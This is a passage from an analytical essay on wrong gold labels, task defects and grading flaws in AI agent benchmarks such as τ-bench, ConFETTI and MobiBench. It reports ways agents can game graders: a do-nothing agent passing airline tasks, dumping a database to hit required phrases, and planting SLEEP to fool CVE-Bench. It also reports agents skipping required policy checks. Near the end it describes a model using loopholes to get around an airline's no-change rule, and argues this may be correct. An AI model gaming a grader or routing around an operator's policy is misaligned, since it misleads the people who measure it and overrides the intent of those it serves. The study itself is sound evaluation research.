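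A bigger concern is that the repair may favour particular models. It examines only items that all three filter models failed, so corrections can raise those models' scores but not lower them. A wrong gold label stays in place if any of the three matched it, which is quite possible for InfiGUI-R1 because it was trained on more than 31,000 AndroidControl examples. The reviewing model is also given the three models' failed attempts before it proposes a new answer, so a tendency they share can end up in the gold label and give them an advantage over models without it.

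Magma-R1, which Leung and colleagues built, gained the most (17.7 points) and overtook InfiGUI-R1. It trained on 2,400 samples from the curated data, though it wasn't one of the filter models. Its gain may partly reflect real skill that was not credited under the old labels, and partly familiarity with how the pipeline writes answers.

Some rewrites make the task easier as well as clearer. The new version of the DeviantArt task specifies which section of the app to open, and finding that section was presumably part of the challenge. Higher scores on the repaired benchmark therefore don't come only from correcting the earlier undercounting.

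### Storing several accepted actions for each step

A more direct remedy is to record several acceptable actions for each step. Wang and colleagues did this for AgentNetBench, a set of 100 recorded computer tasks, 61 on Windows and 39 on macOS. They reviewed each task by hand and also removed redundant actions.

The matching rules are otherwise conventional. A click or scroll must land in a target box, and a scroll must also go in the right direction. The grader scores typed text by edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one string into the other. Keyboard shortcuts must match exactly, and the agent must declare the task finished at the right step.

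Wang and colleagues then compared these offline scores with results on OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark that runs live desktop software. Each agent had up to 15 steps per task.

| Agent | AgentNetBench, step accuracy | OSWorld-Verified, task success |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 64.8% | 3.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 67.0% | 4.4% |
| OpenAI CUA | 73.1% | 26.0% |
| OpenCUA-7B | 75.2% | 24.3% |
| OpenCUA-32B | 79.1% | 29.7% |

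They report that live success follows a power law in step accuracy. We would expect something like this, because if each step succeeded independently with probability $p$, a task of $n$ steps would succeed with probability $p^n$. The power law also explains why a 14-point difference in step accuracy can go with a tenfold difference in completed tasks.

The agents rank in nearly the same order in both columns, except that OpenAI's agent trails OpenCUA-7B offline and beats it live. The OpenCUA models were trained on AgentNet, which is also the source of the test tasks, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this raises the models' offline scores.

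These results support using AgentNetBench as a low-effort substitute for a live test, but they don't establish that the extra accepted actions are the reason its scores track live success. Testing that would require grading the same outputs with only one accepted action per step and checking whether the relationship weakens. Conventional grading also tracks live success to some extent. Qu and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.66 between ordinary step accuracy and AndroidWorld success across six models, although *GUI-Libra* (2026) argues that scores crediting only the demonstrated action can be poor predictors of live success.

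*MobiBench* provides the cleaner test because it grades the same agent on the same tasks with and without accepting the extra actions. To collect these actions, Im and colleagues had two language models suggest candidates for each screen. Annotators then added missing actions and removed bad ones, and three people voted on the result. Accepting the extra actions raised the agent's success rate from 16.18% to 33.97%, close to the 32.27% that human judges gave it. Agreement with the judges rose from 50.15% to 94.72%, almost the same as for AndroidWorld's own live checks.

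### Detours and recovery

*MobiBench* accepts valid actions other than the recorded one, but whichever action the agent chooses, the benchmark shows it the next screen of the original recording and rewrites its history as if it had taken the recorded action.

Accepting alternatives to the recorded action can make a task too easy. Wang and colleagues mention a task that asks the agent to reopen the last closed browser tab, which takes one keyboard shortcut or many steps through the history menu. Suppose the recording uses the shortcut, but the benchmark also accepts a click that opens the menu. An agent that clicks the menu gets credit, and the next recorded screen shows the tab already open. The agent never has to find the tab in the list, where it might have made a mistake.

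Offline grading can also overcount, as Im and colleagues found on the tasks with the most crowded screens. Their agent scored 47.91% on these tasks under *MobiBench* and 29.16% when matched against one recorded action per step, but human judges gave it 17.36%. There were only 16 such tasks, but the gap is large. The offline scores are probably higher because annotators tend to record the shortest route, and the benchmark keeps putting the agent back on it.

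Offline grading is too harsh on agents that can recover from mistakes. A person who opens the wrong menu can close it and carry on, and so can an agent in a live test. *MobiBench*, however, fails the whole task after one wrong action. *How GUI Agents Fail* (2026) makes the same criticism of step-by-step matching in general, which it says reduces controlling a screen to imitating a trajectory.

Recording more mistakes wouldn't solve this by itself. Chai and colleagues let their annotators take wrong steps because agents trained on cleaner recordings had trouble going back to an earlier page. Such recordings are useful for training, but a grader that treated every recorded step as the correct answer would mark an agent wrong for not repeating the annotators' mistakes.

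Some grading methods depend less on a single recorded path. Qu and colleagues build the history from the agent's own earlier actions and reasoning wherever these matched the recording. The resulting scores follow live success more closely, but the screens still come from the recording. *ElderBench* goes further by recording several people doing the same task and merging their paths into a graph, in which equivalent screens become one node and recorded actions lead from node to node. The agent passes if its actions reach the final node, even by a longer route, and it declares the task finished.

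The graph contains only routes that annotators have recorded, and recording them all takes a lot of work. For the AndroidWorld tasks, Im and colleagues estimate that annotators would have to visit about 6,533 pages to cover every valid path, compared with 991 for a single path with extra actions at each step. Even then, if an agent took a wrong action that nobody had recorded, the benchmark would have no next screen to show it.

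## How often are the gold labels themselves wrong?

A benchmark that accepts every spelling of a value and every sensible route through an app can still fail a correct agent if the stored answer is wrong. To find such a label error, a person has to read the request, work out the right action and compare it with the stored one. Only a few agent benchmarks have been reviewed this way. Two of the best-documented cases are ConFETTI, the set of human-written conversations in which BFCL's checker passed nothing, and τ-bench, whose airline tasks several groups have examined.

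### The corrections to ConFETTI

ConFETTI has 506 entries drawn from 109 conversations, and each entry tests the next function call at one point in a conversation. *Switchcraft* describes a two-round check of the whole set, which began after a reading of early results turned up wrong gold calls.

In each round, a verifier model (GPT-5) received the conversation so far, the descriptions of the available functions and the current gold call. If it flagged the gold call as wrong, it also generated a replacement and an explanation. A human reviewer then read each flagged entry and accepted the replacement, declined it, or skipped the entry to edit it by hand. The reviewer typically skipped an entry when the replacement wasn't quite right, or when the user's words needed correcting instead of the gold call. The second round rechecked the hand-edited entries and served as a consistency check.

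The researchers changed 71 gold calls (14.0% of the set) and edited the conversation in 86 entries (17%). Of those 86 conversations, 85 had a date without a year, such as a request to fly on 25 December, and one needed the words "in California". Nineteen entries needed both kinds of repair, so the researchers changed 138 entries in total (27%).

Only the 71 are label errors, and the 86 are task defects. The 27% is the share of entries that could have produced an unfair verdict for either reason, so it is not the rate of wrong labels.

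An earlier version of the paper sorts its 69 corrections as follows. The two corrections added since then belong to the last three rows.

| Kind of error | Count | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect argument value | 21 | The user asks about a savings account, and the gold call has the number of the checking account. |
| Wrong function | 14 | The user asks what an insurance policy covers, and the gold call fetches general policy information. |
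| Incorrect free text | 7 | The user says "white elephant RSVP", and the gold email has the subject "Secret Santa RSVP". |
| Format error | 16 | The function expects a plain date, and the gold call has a timestamp with the impossible hour 24. |
| Wrong date or time | 5 | The gold call books the 4:20 PM Eastern appointment at 09:20 UTC. |
| Faulty tracking of the conversation | 6 | The assistant has computed the distances to two New York airports but not to LaGuardia, and the gold call searches for flights to LaGuardia anyway. |

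Each correction counts once, under its most serious fault. The harm an error does depends partly on the comparison rule. The format row includes gold values with the wrong capitalisation or a trailing space, and a checker that ignores case and spacing would pass a correct call despite these errors. It would not help with the savings account error.

The row for dates and times also shows that label errors can be hard to distinguish from task defects. It includes gold calls with an arbitrary past year that the user never mentioned, which is nearly the same fault that led the researchers to reword 85 requests.

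The 14.0% is probably too low. If GPT-5 marked an entry correct, the software recorded it as reviewed and no person read it. GPT-5 was also shown the existing gold call, which may have made it more likely to accept a plausible mistake. If it caught 80% of the wrong labels, to pick an illustrative figure, the true number would be about 89, or 17.5% of the set. A person could estimate the true number by reading a random sample of the entries that GPT-5 passed.

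The scores show no sign that using an OpenAI model as the verifier pulled the new labels towards the answers that OpenAI's models tend to give. Of the eight models tested on 52 held-out ConFETTI entries, Qwen-3.5-9B, a small model from Alibaba, scored highest at 48.1%, while the six OpenAI models scored between 32.7% and 38.5%. All eight failed the same 17 entries, and it's unclear from the scores alone whether these entries are hard or include wrong labels that GPT-5 missed.

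### How τ-bench's creators looked for bad labels

Yao and colleagues released τ-bench in June 2024 with 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. They ran each retail task more than 40 times and inspected those with few or no passes. This can catch arbitrary errors in the gold database, because neither a good agent nor a bad one is likely to reproduce them, so 40 failures in a row are a warning sign. The method also saves a lot of reading, since a person only has to study the suspicious tasks.

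However, it misses wrong labels that agents can reproduce. Let $q$ be the probability that a run ends in the same wrong state as the gold label. In 40 runs, the task gets $40q$ passes on average. If agents make the annotator's mistake a quarter of the time, the task averages 10 passes and looks like a sound but fairly hard task.

τ²-bench added a telecom domain in June 2025, but the airline and retail tasks kept their old faults. Model developers went on reporting scores on them.

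### What Amazon's audit changed

In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues at Amazon (2025) reviewed every airline and retail task in τ-Bench by hand. They corrected the gold actions, added detail to the customers' instructions and published the result as τ-Bench Verified. They estimate that faults in the original tasks had capped scores at roughly 70% for airline and 92% for retail.

They describe 31 of the 50 airline instructions and 53 of the 115 retail instructions as under-specified. In one example, a customer with two credit cards on file wants to pay with "the credit card", but the benchmark accepts only one of them. These are task defects, and the remedy was to lengthen the instructions.

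Their list of changes to the gold actions has 24 airline entries and 18 retail entries. It would be easy to read this as 42 wrong labels, but the entries are of several kinds:

| What the correction does | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| Changes the outcome that the label requires | 18 | 8 |
| Accepts a further outcome as well | 3 | 2 |
| Accepts another order or route to the same outcome | 2 | 6 |
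| Changes only calls that look something up or do arithmetic | 1 | 2 |

Only the tasks in the first row have clear label errors. They make up 18 of 50 airline tasks (36%) and 8 of 115 retail tasks (7%). These counts are close to what the estimated ceilings imply, since a 70% ceiling would mean about 15 unpassable airline tasks and a 92% ceiling about nine unpassable retail tasks.

The entries in the second row are matching errors. For instance, when a shopper cancels an order, either "no longer needed" or "ordered by mistake" could be a fair reason to record, but the old label had only one. The entries in the last two rows probably changed few verdicts, because τ-bench grades the final database, not the steps taken to reach it.

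In three of the eight retail errors, the gold call exchanges an item for the same item, although the shop's policy says an exchange must be for a different option. Any agent that finds the right replacement therefore fails. In one case, a customer wants to exchange an item for the cheapest version available, and the gold call exchanges item 8069050545 for item 8069050545. The other two cases involve an e-reader and a pair of boots.

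The airline errors are more varied. Five gold labels cancel a booking too early, for example before the customer has chosen which of two flights to drop. Two give a customer a certificate as compensation for a delay, one for $150 and the other for $50. The airline's policy allows this only if the customer changes or cancels the flight, and neither customer wants to. In another three tasks, the customer needs a cancellation, a change of dates or a new booking, but the list of gold actions is empty, so an agent that left the database unchanged would have passed the database check.

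At least one correction is debatable. In one task, a customer tells the agent that someone has already approved a cancellation over the phone. The old gold actions only look up the customer and the reservation. Cuadron and colleagues added the cancellation, reasoning that the agent should act on the approval once it has verified the reservation. But neither lookup verifies the phone call. The old label may have been a deliberate test of whether an agent gives in to a claim it can't check, and an airline could reasonably want it to refuse. If so, the original set had 17 airline errors rather than 18, and the correction introduced a new one.

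### Scores before and after the corrections

Cuadron and colleagues ran three models on the old and new tasks and averaged three runs of each.

| Model | Airline, old | Airline, corrected | Retail, old | Retail, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Thinking-235B | 49.3% | 58.5% | 64.3% | 66.9% |
| GPT-5 (medium reasoning) | 45.3% | 78.9% | 77.1% | 81.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% | 73.3% | 82.3% |

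Every score rose, and the airline scores rose much more than the retail scores, as we'd expect from airline's larger share of wrong labels. GPT-5 gained 33.6 points on airline, about 17 of the 50 tasks, and went from last of the three models to first.

These gains don't measure the effect of the wrong labels alone, because the corrected set also has clearer instructions. Separating the two effects would require running the models on the new instructions with the old gold actions, or the reverse. The gains are also net figures, because a model that used to pass a task by making the annotator's mistake now fails it, which offsets some of its gains elsewhere. That may partly explain why Qwen3 gained only 9.2 points on airline, although it could simply be a weaker agent.

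The corrections also changed how much SABER appeared to help. SABER is a safeguard that reminds an agent of the rules and makes it ask the customer for confirmation before it changes anything in the database. It raised GPT-5's score by 17.3 points on the old airline tasks but by only 3.1 on the corrected ones, while Qwen3's gain grew from 14.0 points to 19.7. The gains were larger on the corrected tasks in only four of six comparisons, although the paper describes them as consistently larger.

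### Princeton's clean subset and the maintainers' fixes

Princeton University's HAL (Holistic Agent Leaderboard) project dropped the bad airline tasks instead of repairing them. Its leaderboard for the full set, *τ-bench (airline, original)*, has a warning that 24 of the 50 tasks have known problems in grading or specification. *τ-bench (airline, clean)* ranks agents on the other 26.

The problems fall into four groups. Two are label errors:

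- incorrect answer keys, such as wrong passenger details or a value of the wrong type;
- answer keys that contradict the airline's policy, such as a forbidden cancellation or a certificate issued without its preconditions.

The other two are task defects:

- ambiguous or under-specified descriptions;
- dates in the past, which make the requested action impossible.

Princeton gives one total for all four groups, so the 48% can't be read as a rate of wrong labels. It also doesn't independently confirm Amazon's audit, because both leaderboards cite *SABER*, whose list of airline corrections also has 24 entries. But the two teams don't seem to apply the same standard to instructions. Even if all 24 excluded tasks were among the 31 that Cuadron and colleagues found under-specified, seven under-specified tasks would remain in the clean subset.

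The 13 entries on each leaderboard average 44.4% on all 50 tasks and 62.0% on the 26 clean ones. If both leaderboards list the same 13 agents, those agents passed about 25% of their runs on the 24 excluded tasks. So they passed some of these tasks fairly often, either because the fault didn't affect the verdict or because they ended in the same wrong state as the label. Searching for tasks that no agent passes would have missed at least some of them.

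The benchmark's maintainers repaired the tasks in March 2026 and released the new version, τ³-Bench, on 18 March, according to Victor Barres, one of the maintainers. Sierra, the company where Yao and colleagues created the benchmark, announced that the release included fixes from outside audits, mainly Amazon's, and from other contributors, including Anthropic. According to the notes in the benchmark's code repository, there were more than 75 task fixes. The maintainers removed incorrect expected actions, clarified ambiguous instructions, fixed impossible constraints, and added missing instructions for what the customer should do when the preferred option isn't available.

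Of these four kinds, removing an incorrect expected action is the clearest repair of a label error. The total of 75 isn't broken down by kind, and it includes fixes outside the original 165 tasks. The repository lists airline, retail and banking fixes, while the announcement mentions airline, retail and telecom. Dividing 75 by 165 therefore wouldn't give a meaningful error rate.

By then, wrong airline and retail labels had been in use for 21 months. The original repository is still available, with a notice that it is out of date, so a τ-bench score is hard to interpret without the benchmark version.

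### How a wrong label stays hidden

A failed task looks the same in a benchmark's report whether the agent or the label was wrong. Most people reading about a failure look first for a mistake by the agent, and in a long conversation they can usually find one.

Low scores then look like difficulty. Let $\varepsilon$ be the share of tasks with a wrong label, $a$ the probability that the agent handles a sound task correctly, and $r$ the probability that it reproduces a wrong label. Its expected score is

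$$s = (1-\varepsilon)\,a + \varepsilon r.$$

An agent that never makes a mistake has $a = 1$ and $r = 0$, so it scores $1-\varepsilon$. Amazon's estimated ceilings for τ-bench are 92% on the retail tasks and 70% on the airline tasks. When τ-bench came out, GPT-4o passed about 61% of the retail tasks and 35% of the airline tasks. With $r = 0$, those scores correspond to about 66% and 50% of the tasks that an agent could pass, so the gap shrinks from 26 points to 16. This rough calculation suggests that errors in the gold labels caused a good part of the airline tasks' apparent extra difficulty.

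The ceiling is hard to notice while every agent scores far below it. In retail, with $\varepsilon = 0.08$ and $r = 0$, assume that the agent does as well on mislabelled tasks as on sound ones. If it acts correctly 60% of the time, about 11% of its recorded failures are tasks that it did correctly. If it acts correctly 95% of the time, that share is about 60%. Someone who reads a few of a weak agent's failures will therefore probably conclude that the grading is fine, even though the same labels would cause most of a much better agent's failures.

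Some tasks in Terminal-Bench (2026), a benchmark of command-line tasks graded by test scripts, looked harder than they were, mostly because of defects in the tasks themselves. Its maintainers repaired 28 tasks for version 2.1. After the repairs, every task had been solved by at least one agent, including several that none had solved before. The largest gains came from tasks where outside software had changed, the computing resources didn't match the task, or the instructions were wrong.

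Ambiguous tasks can also make an agent look unreliable. Yao and colleagues report pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all of $k$ attempts at the same task. Consider the customer with two credit cards who asks to pay with "the credit card". An agent that picks either card with equal probability passes half the time, and its chance of passing four times in a row is $0.5^4$, or about 6%, even though the request allows either card.

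The hardest label errors to find are those that agents also make. In the old version of that airline task, an agent passes if it sends $150 to a customer who isn't entitled to it and fails if it follows the policy. Nobody is likely to investigate the pass, and if several models tend to offer compensation, their agreement will make the label look more trustworthy.

Wrong labels can also affect research on why agents fail. Cuadron and colleagues compared the number of database-changing actions in each run with the number in a reference plan. For Claude Sonnet 4 on the airline tasks, each extra or missing action was associated with a 96% reduction in the odds of success. Lookups and other harmless steps mattered much less. They conclude that agents fail mainly at the steps that change the database, which is plausible. But if a reference plan contains one of the premature cancellations, an agent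 that correctly doesn't cancel is one action short, and the benchmark fails it. If the analysis used the uncorrected reference plans, some of the effect comes from the labels.

### Why the rates can't be averaged

The audits with usable counts are listed below, with label errors and task defects in separate columns where the audit allows it.

| Benchmark | Audit | Wrong gold label | Task defect | Both kinds together |
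|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConFETTI | *Switchcraft* | 71 of 506 (14%) | 86 of 506 (17%) | 138 of 506 (27%) |
| τ-bench, airline | Cuadron and colleagues | 18 of 50 (36%) | 31 of 50 (62%) | not given |
| τ-bench, retail | Cuadron and colleagues | 8 of 115 (7%) | 53 of 115 (46%) | not given |
| τ-bench, airline | Princeton | not given | not given | 24 of 50 (48%) |

*Benchmarks as Software*, which describes the audit behind the Terminal-Bench repairs, reports that 28 of 89 tasks (31%) were defective. This figure counts faults in the tasks, and the benchmark has no gold actions to match, so it isn't comparable to Princeton's 48%. The 30% estimate for AndroidControl combines all three causes of a wrong verdict.

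Averaging would also count the same evidence more than once, because the Amazon audit, Princeton's warning and the maintainers' fixes all concern the same airline tasks, and the later two draw on the first. The tasks that Kim, Nam and colleagues (2026) left out when they adapted τ-bench can't be counted as errors. They kept only 27 of the 50 airline tasks and 71 of the 115 retail tasks, but they were studying how agents recover when a customer asks for something unclear or unsupported, and a correctly labeled task can be unsuitable for that.

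The unit matters as well. ConFETTI's 14% is a rate per turn, whereas a τ-bench task is a whole conversation. ConFETTI has 506 turns in 109 conversations, or about 4.6 per conversation. If the errors were spread at random, the share of conversations with at least one wrong label would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.14)^{4.6} \approx 50\%.$$

The real share is probably lower, since errors tend to cluster around a careless annotator or a confusing function. Even so, the same 71 errors could appear as 14% in one table and about half in another.

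Auditors also don't choose benchmarks at random. The *Switchcraft* researchers reviewed ConFETTI's labels because they had already found mistakes in them, and Cuadron and colleagues re-audited τ-bench after finding contradictions in it. Benchmarks that nobody has had reason to suspect may well have fewer wrong labels than these two. But some of them may have escaped suspicion only because agents still score too low for anyone to notice that wrong labels limit the score.

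## Does grading by execution or final state solve the problem?

Grading by execution or final state removes many matching errors, as in the restaurant booking example from the first section, but it doesn't fix label errors. It also passes some agents that reached the right outcome without following the rules.

### Three ways to grade an outcome

τ-bench compares whole databases. Yao and colleagues wrote its tools as Python functions, some of which change the database (seven in retail, six in airline) while the others only look things up or calculate. The same call on the same database always has the same effect, so the grader can produce the gold state by running the gold actions on a fresh copy. Let $s_0$ be the starting database, $g$ the gold actions, $a$ the agent's calls, and $T(s_0, x)$ the database after running the calls $x$. The score is

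$$r = r_{\text{action}} \times r_{\text{output}},$$

where $r_{\text{action}} = 1$ if $T(s_0, a) = T(s_0, g)$ and 0 otherwise, and $r_{\text{output}} = 1$ if the agent's replies contain every required phrase. Because the score is a product, an agent that fails either part gets nothing.

BFCL's multi-turn tests check the results of the agent's calls as well as the final state. Patil and colleagues built simulated environments for these tests, including a file system, a messaging service and a trading account. As *Switchcraft* describes the rule, the agent can make up to 21 calls in a turn and sees each result before making the next call. The turn is correct if the final state equals the gold state and the agent's results include every result that the gold calls returned.

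The second condition matters when a request changes nothing, such as a question about a share price, because the final state is the same whether or not the agent looked up the answer. It also affects requests that change something. In one BFCL conversation, the user wants to buy 150 shares at the market price. The gold calls look up the stock, find a price of $457.23 and place the order. An agent that guessed $457.23 would leave the account in the same state, but it would fail because it never obtained the lookup's result.

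τ²-bench's telecom tasks use task-specific assertions, which are small tests of particular conditions, such as whether the customer's mobile data now works. Sierra assembled the tasks from small actions, such as switching on mobile data, each of which leaves a trace that a program can check. The simulated customer also acts in these tasks, for example by restarting the phone, so the agent's own calls are only part of what solves the problem.

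The table gives the verdict each design should return when the gold label is right.

| What the agent does | Whole database (τ-bench) | State and gold results (BFCL multi-turn) | Assertions (τ²-bench telecom) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes extra lookups, then completes the task | pass | pass | pass |
| Gets an error message, corrects the call and completes the task | pass | pass | pass |
| Reaches the right state but skips one of the gold lookups | pass | fail, unless another call returned the same result | pass |
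| Completes the task and also changes an unrelated record | fail | fail | pass, unless an assertion covers that record |

### What running the calls repairs

Executing the call removes several of the faults in BFCL's single-turn checker. If the agent omits `page=0`, the function fills in the default. If it makes three independent calls in a different order, the results are the same. The function either accepts "CHI" for Chicago or returns an error, so nobody has to decide whether the abbreviation is acceptable.

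Detours also no longer affect the grade, because an agent can look up a customer twice, or find a flight by searching instead of by its number, without changing the final database. This helps agents that check more than the annotator did because they are unsure.

The best-measured benefit is credit for recovering from errors. *Switchcraft* tested eight models on 1,490 BFCL turns and found that the share of correct turns with at least one failed call ranged from 12.3% for GPT-5.4 to 45.0% for Qwen-3.5-9B. A rule that required the agent's calls to match the gold calls one for one would have failed all of these turns.

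Some of these may not be recoveries, though, because the failed call may have come after the model had already solved the turn. The researchers' test program required a tool call in every request, so seven of the eight models kept calling tools until they reached the limit of 21. GPT-5.3-chat, for instance, repeatedly used the `echo` command to report its answer. Kimi-K2.5 provides better evidence because its API didn't enforce this requirement. It ended 97% of its turns itself, typically after three calls, and 17.5% of its correct turns included a failed call.

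Credit for recovery is also limited. In the *Switchcraft* tests, each turn starts from the gold state, so an agent can't repair a mistake from an earlier turn. BFCL's own score for a whole conversation requires every turn to pass, so it doesn't reward a late repair either. In τ-bench's retail domain, some mistakes can't be repaired because the shop allows only one return or exchange per delivered order. The grader is right to fail an agent that exchanges the wrong item.

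State-based grading is also good at catching changes that an agent should not have made. In 11 *τ²-bench* episodes that human annotators labelled, the agent changed the database when the policy didn't allow it. Im's LLM judge passed at least 10 of them. A simple program that checked only whether the task called for a change and whether one had occurred caught all 11.

### Wrong gold states and harmless differences

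Replaying a wrong gold action, such as the retail calls that exchange an item for itself, produces a wrong gold state. The replay can also hide the error from the benchmark's maintainers. Zhu and colleagues recommend writing an automatic solver for each task to show that the task is set up correctly. A solver that only runs the gold actions will always pass the database check, because the same actions produced the gold state. The solver has to work from the customer's request to be an independent test.

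The gold state could also be wrong because a gold call fails during the replay. Yao and colleagues' functions return an error when, for example, the payment method isn't on the customer's profile. If a gold call contained such a mistake and nobody checked the replay for errors, the database would stay unchanged, and the agent would have to leave it unchanged too to match the gold state.

Required phrases can be wrong, like any other gold label. Vaghasiya and colleagues describe a customer who wants to cancel two reservations and asks what the remaining flights cost. They cost $402 and $306, and the agent correctly gives the total as $708. All five expected actions and the final database match, but the run fails because the label requires the phrase "1628". Yao and colleagues write that a pass might be necessary but not sufficient for success, but in this case the agent succeeded without passing.

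Even a correct gold state can be too narrow. Databases often store text exactly as the agent wrote it. If an agent enters a meeting's location as "Office conference room" instead of "office conference room", the calendar record will be different, and a strict comparison will have the same string-matching problem that execution was supposed to remove. Some of τ-bench's retail tasks were too narrow in a similar way because they accepted only one cancellation reason.

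Two of Zhu and colleagues' recommendations are in tension here. The gold label should include every state that a successful agent could reach, and the comparison should cover irrelevant parts of the environment as well as relevant ones. Covering irrelevant parts catches an agent that cancels somebody else's booking, but also one that leaves a temporary file behind, which may be harmless. The *Switchcraft* runs had a similar problem because a model that solved a turn but had to keep calling tools could break its own solution with an unnecessary change.

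Assertions avoid penalizing most harmless differences, but they depend on someone choosing the right conditions. For example, CVE-Bench, a benchmark of attacks on web applications, includes a kind of attack that makes a database pause when the attacker's guess is right, so the delay reveals the data. The grader looked for a SLEEP command in the database's log, but a command can appear in the log without running. Agents could pass by putting SLEEP anywhere in a query, and Zhu and colleagues estimate that this inflated performance by 32.5%.

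Running calls also requires a working environment. Some tasks in OSWorld, a desktop benchmark, use real websites. When Zhu and colleagues examined OSWorld's Chrome section, changes to those sites had broken 13 of the 46 tasks, lowering the tested agent's score by 28 percentage points. *Switchcraft* reports losing 98 of 745 long-conversation turns because rebuilding BFCL's file system produced a duplicate-file error before any model could make its first call. A reader who saw only the scores would mistake these for model failures.

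### An agent that does nothing

Customer-service benchmarks need some requests that the agent should refuse, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. In τ-bench, the gold state for such a request is the starting database, so any agent that doesn't change the database can pass. Zhu and colleagues tested a trivial agent that returned empty responses. It passed 38% of the airline tasks, compared with about 35% for GPT-4o, and 6% of the retail tasks.

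This result violates both validity criteria from the first section. Task validity fails because the trivial agent passes without knowing anything about airline rules. Outcome validity fails because the agent passes even though the customer asked for help and got no answer. Zhu and colleagues turned the two criteria into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist and applied it to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had flaws in task validity and seven in outcome validity.

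A second shortcut is to print the entire database. The output will then include the required phrase in the 2% of airline tasks and 3.6% of retail tasks where that phrase is copied directly from the database. An agent that uses both shortcuts scores about 40% on the airline tasks.

The leaderboards were probably not full of silent agents, since no serious developer would submit one. But an ordinary score still combines two abilities, making the right change and recognizing when to make none. When 38% of tasks require no change, a score of 35% could come from an agent that passes 92% of those tasks and none of the others, or from one that passes 56% of the tasks that need a change and never refuses a request, and the difference would matter to an airline using the agent.

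The tasks still have some value because an agent that tries to help can fail them by making a change it should have refused to make. GPT-4o scored lower overall than the silent agent, so it must have failed some tasks that the silent agent passed, presumably in this way.

Removing these tasks would therefore hide a real weakness. Reporting their scores separately, next to the score of a do-nothing agent, would keep the information and make it easier to interpret. The grader could also require the agent to tell the customer that the request isn't possible, but checking for a particular phrase would bring back the problems of string matching, and an LLM judge would introduce its own errors. A do-nothing agent is less likely to pass the telecom tasks, since the customer starts with a fault that someone has to fix.

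### A correct outcome without the required check

An agent can also do the right thing by luck. Suppose an airline allows cancellation within 24 hours of booking, and a customer says, truthfully, that they booked this morning. An agent that looks up the booking date and an agent that takes the customer's word for it both cancel the reservation, and the final databases are identical.

Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Miss*, call the second case a near-miss or latent policy failure. They looked for such cases in *τ²-bench*'s airline domain, using the tasks as Amazon had corrected them. Their method builds on ToolGuard, a system that uses a language model to turn a written policy into code that checks each proposed change. It works as follows:

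1. Take a run whose final state matches the gold state, and find each call that changed the database.
2. Run the policy code for that call, and note which lookups it needs. For the cancellation, it needs the reservation's details.
3. Search the agent's earlier calls for that lookup, or for another that returns the same information.
4. If there is none, count a near-miss.

They ran six models on the 50 tasks four times each, for 200 runs per model.

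| Model | Runs with a change to the database | Near-misses, as a share of those runs | Near-misses, as a share of all 200 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 chat | 98 | 17.3% | 8.5% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 97 | 14.4% | 7.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 85 | 14.0% | 6.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 116 | 12.1% | 7.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93 | 8.6% | 4.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 144 | 8.4% | 6.1% |

The 8–17% range in the paper's abstract comes from the third column. Im cites it as a share of state-changing calls, but it is a share of runs, and a run can contain several such calls.

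The denominator also seems to include failed runs. Qwen2.5-72B failed 61% of its 200 runs, so it passed only about 78, yet the table lists 144 runs with a change. Its roughly 12 near-misses are about 15% of the runs it passed, so 8.4% understates how often this model skipped a check in a run that passed.

The method's accuracy depends on the code that searches the agent's history. One of the researchers read about 400 runs by hand and found a near-miss rate of 7% for both Claude Sonnet 4 and Kimi-K2.5. Search code written by Claude Sonnet 4 matched the hand labels exactly, and the researchers used it for the main results. Code written by GPT-5.1-Codex gave rates of 17% and 20% on the same runs because it often missed lookups that the agent had made. The hand labels cover only two of the six models in the table, so the rates for the other four assume that the code works equally well on their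 runs.

Agents most often skipped looking up a flight's status, which they should check before moving a customer to that flight. The researchers had added the tool for this lookup because the benchmark lacked one. They also accepted a flight search that returned the same information, so the agents did fail to check the status, but the rate might be different with the original tools.

*PolicyGuide* (2026) counts calls instead of runs and includes only runs that passed. For an agent without safeguards, 25.4% of successful changes in the airline domain lacked at least one required lookup, compared with 47.6% in retail and none in telecom. The 17% and 25% figures come from different policy code, so the gap between them doesn't mean that agents got worse. But the results suggest that the airline tasks are not unusual.

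None of these near-misses ended with a forbidden cancellation or an unearned refund, so the official passes are correct if the benchmark is supposed to measure whether the customer got the right result. As a measure of whether an airline could trust the agent with the public, they are misleading, because a customer who lied about the booking date might have received the same cancellation.

A benchmark can test whether an agent checks a customer's claim without reading the agent's steps. It could include each task twice, once with an honest customer and once with a customer whose claim is false. An agent that never checks would pass the first version and fail the second. τ-bench already has some tasks that test whether the agent follows policy, but including both versions for every claim would make the comparison systematic.

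Graders can also check the agent's steps. *Willful Disobedience* describes AgentPex, a tool that extracts rules from an agent's instructions and checks the full record of a run against them. The paper tests it on 424 *τ²-bench* runs. BFCL's rule on gold results would also catch some skipped lookups. However, it would fail an agent that got the same fact from a different function whose result looked different, so searching for equivalent lookups is fairer.

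### The basic economy ticket

The policy clearly requires the checks that agents skip, but in the best-known dispute over a *τ²-bench* verdict, people disagree about what the policy allows.

The airline's policy does not allow changes to basic economy flights, and the benchmark counts refusal as the correct response. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* describes a run in which a customer with such a booking wanted to fly two days later. The policy lets any passenger change cabin and lets passengers outside basic economy change flights, so the model planned to upgrade the cabin and then change the flights. In its reasoning, it wrote, "This would cost more money, but it's a legitimate path within the policy!" The benchmark scored the run as a failure.

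Anthropic's system card for the model adds that this happened repeatedly across different versions during development. Sometimes the model also planned to move the customer back to the cheaper cabin after the change. A second loophole was to cancel the reservation and book a new one for the desired dates, on the grounds that this wasn't a "modification". The model seemed moved by the customers' circumstances, and wrote "This is heartbreaking" when one had to rebook after a death in the family.

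There is a good case for calling the upgrade correct. The policy explicitly permits each step, and the agent had no other source of information about what the airline wanted. The customer pays for the higher cabin, so the airline loses little. The benchmark's creators also seem to accept similar manoeuvres. In the example Yao and colleagues use to introduce the airline domain, an agent refuses to change a basic economy flight and then proposes cancelling and rebooking, which is the second loophole.

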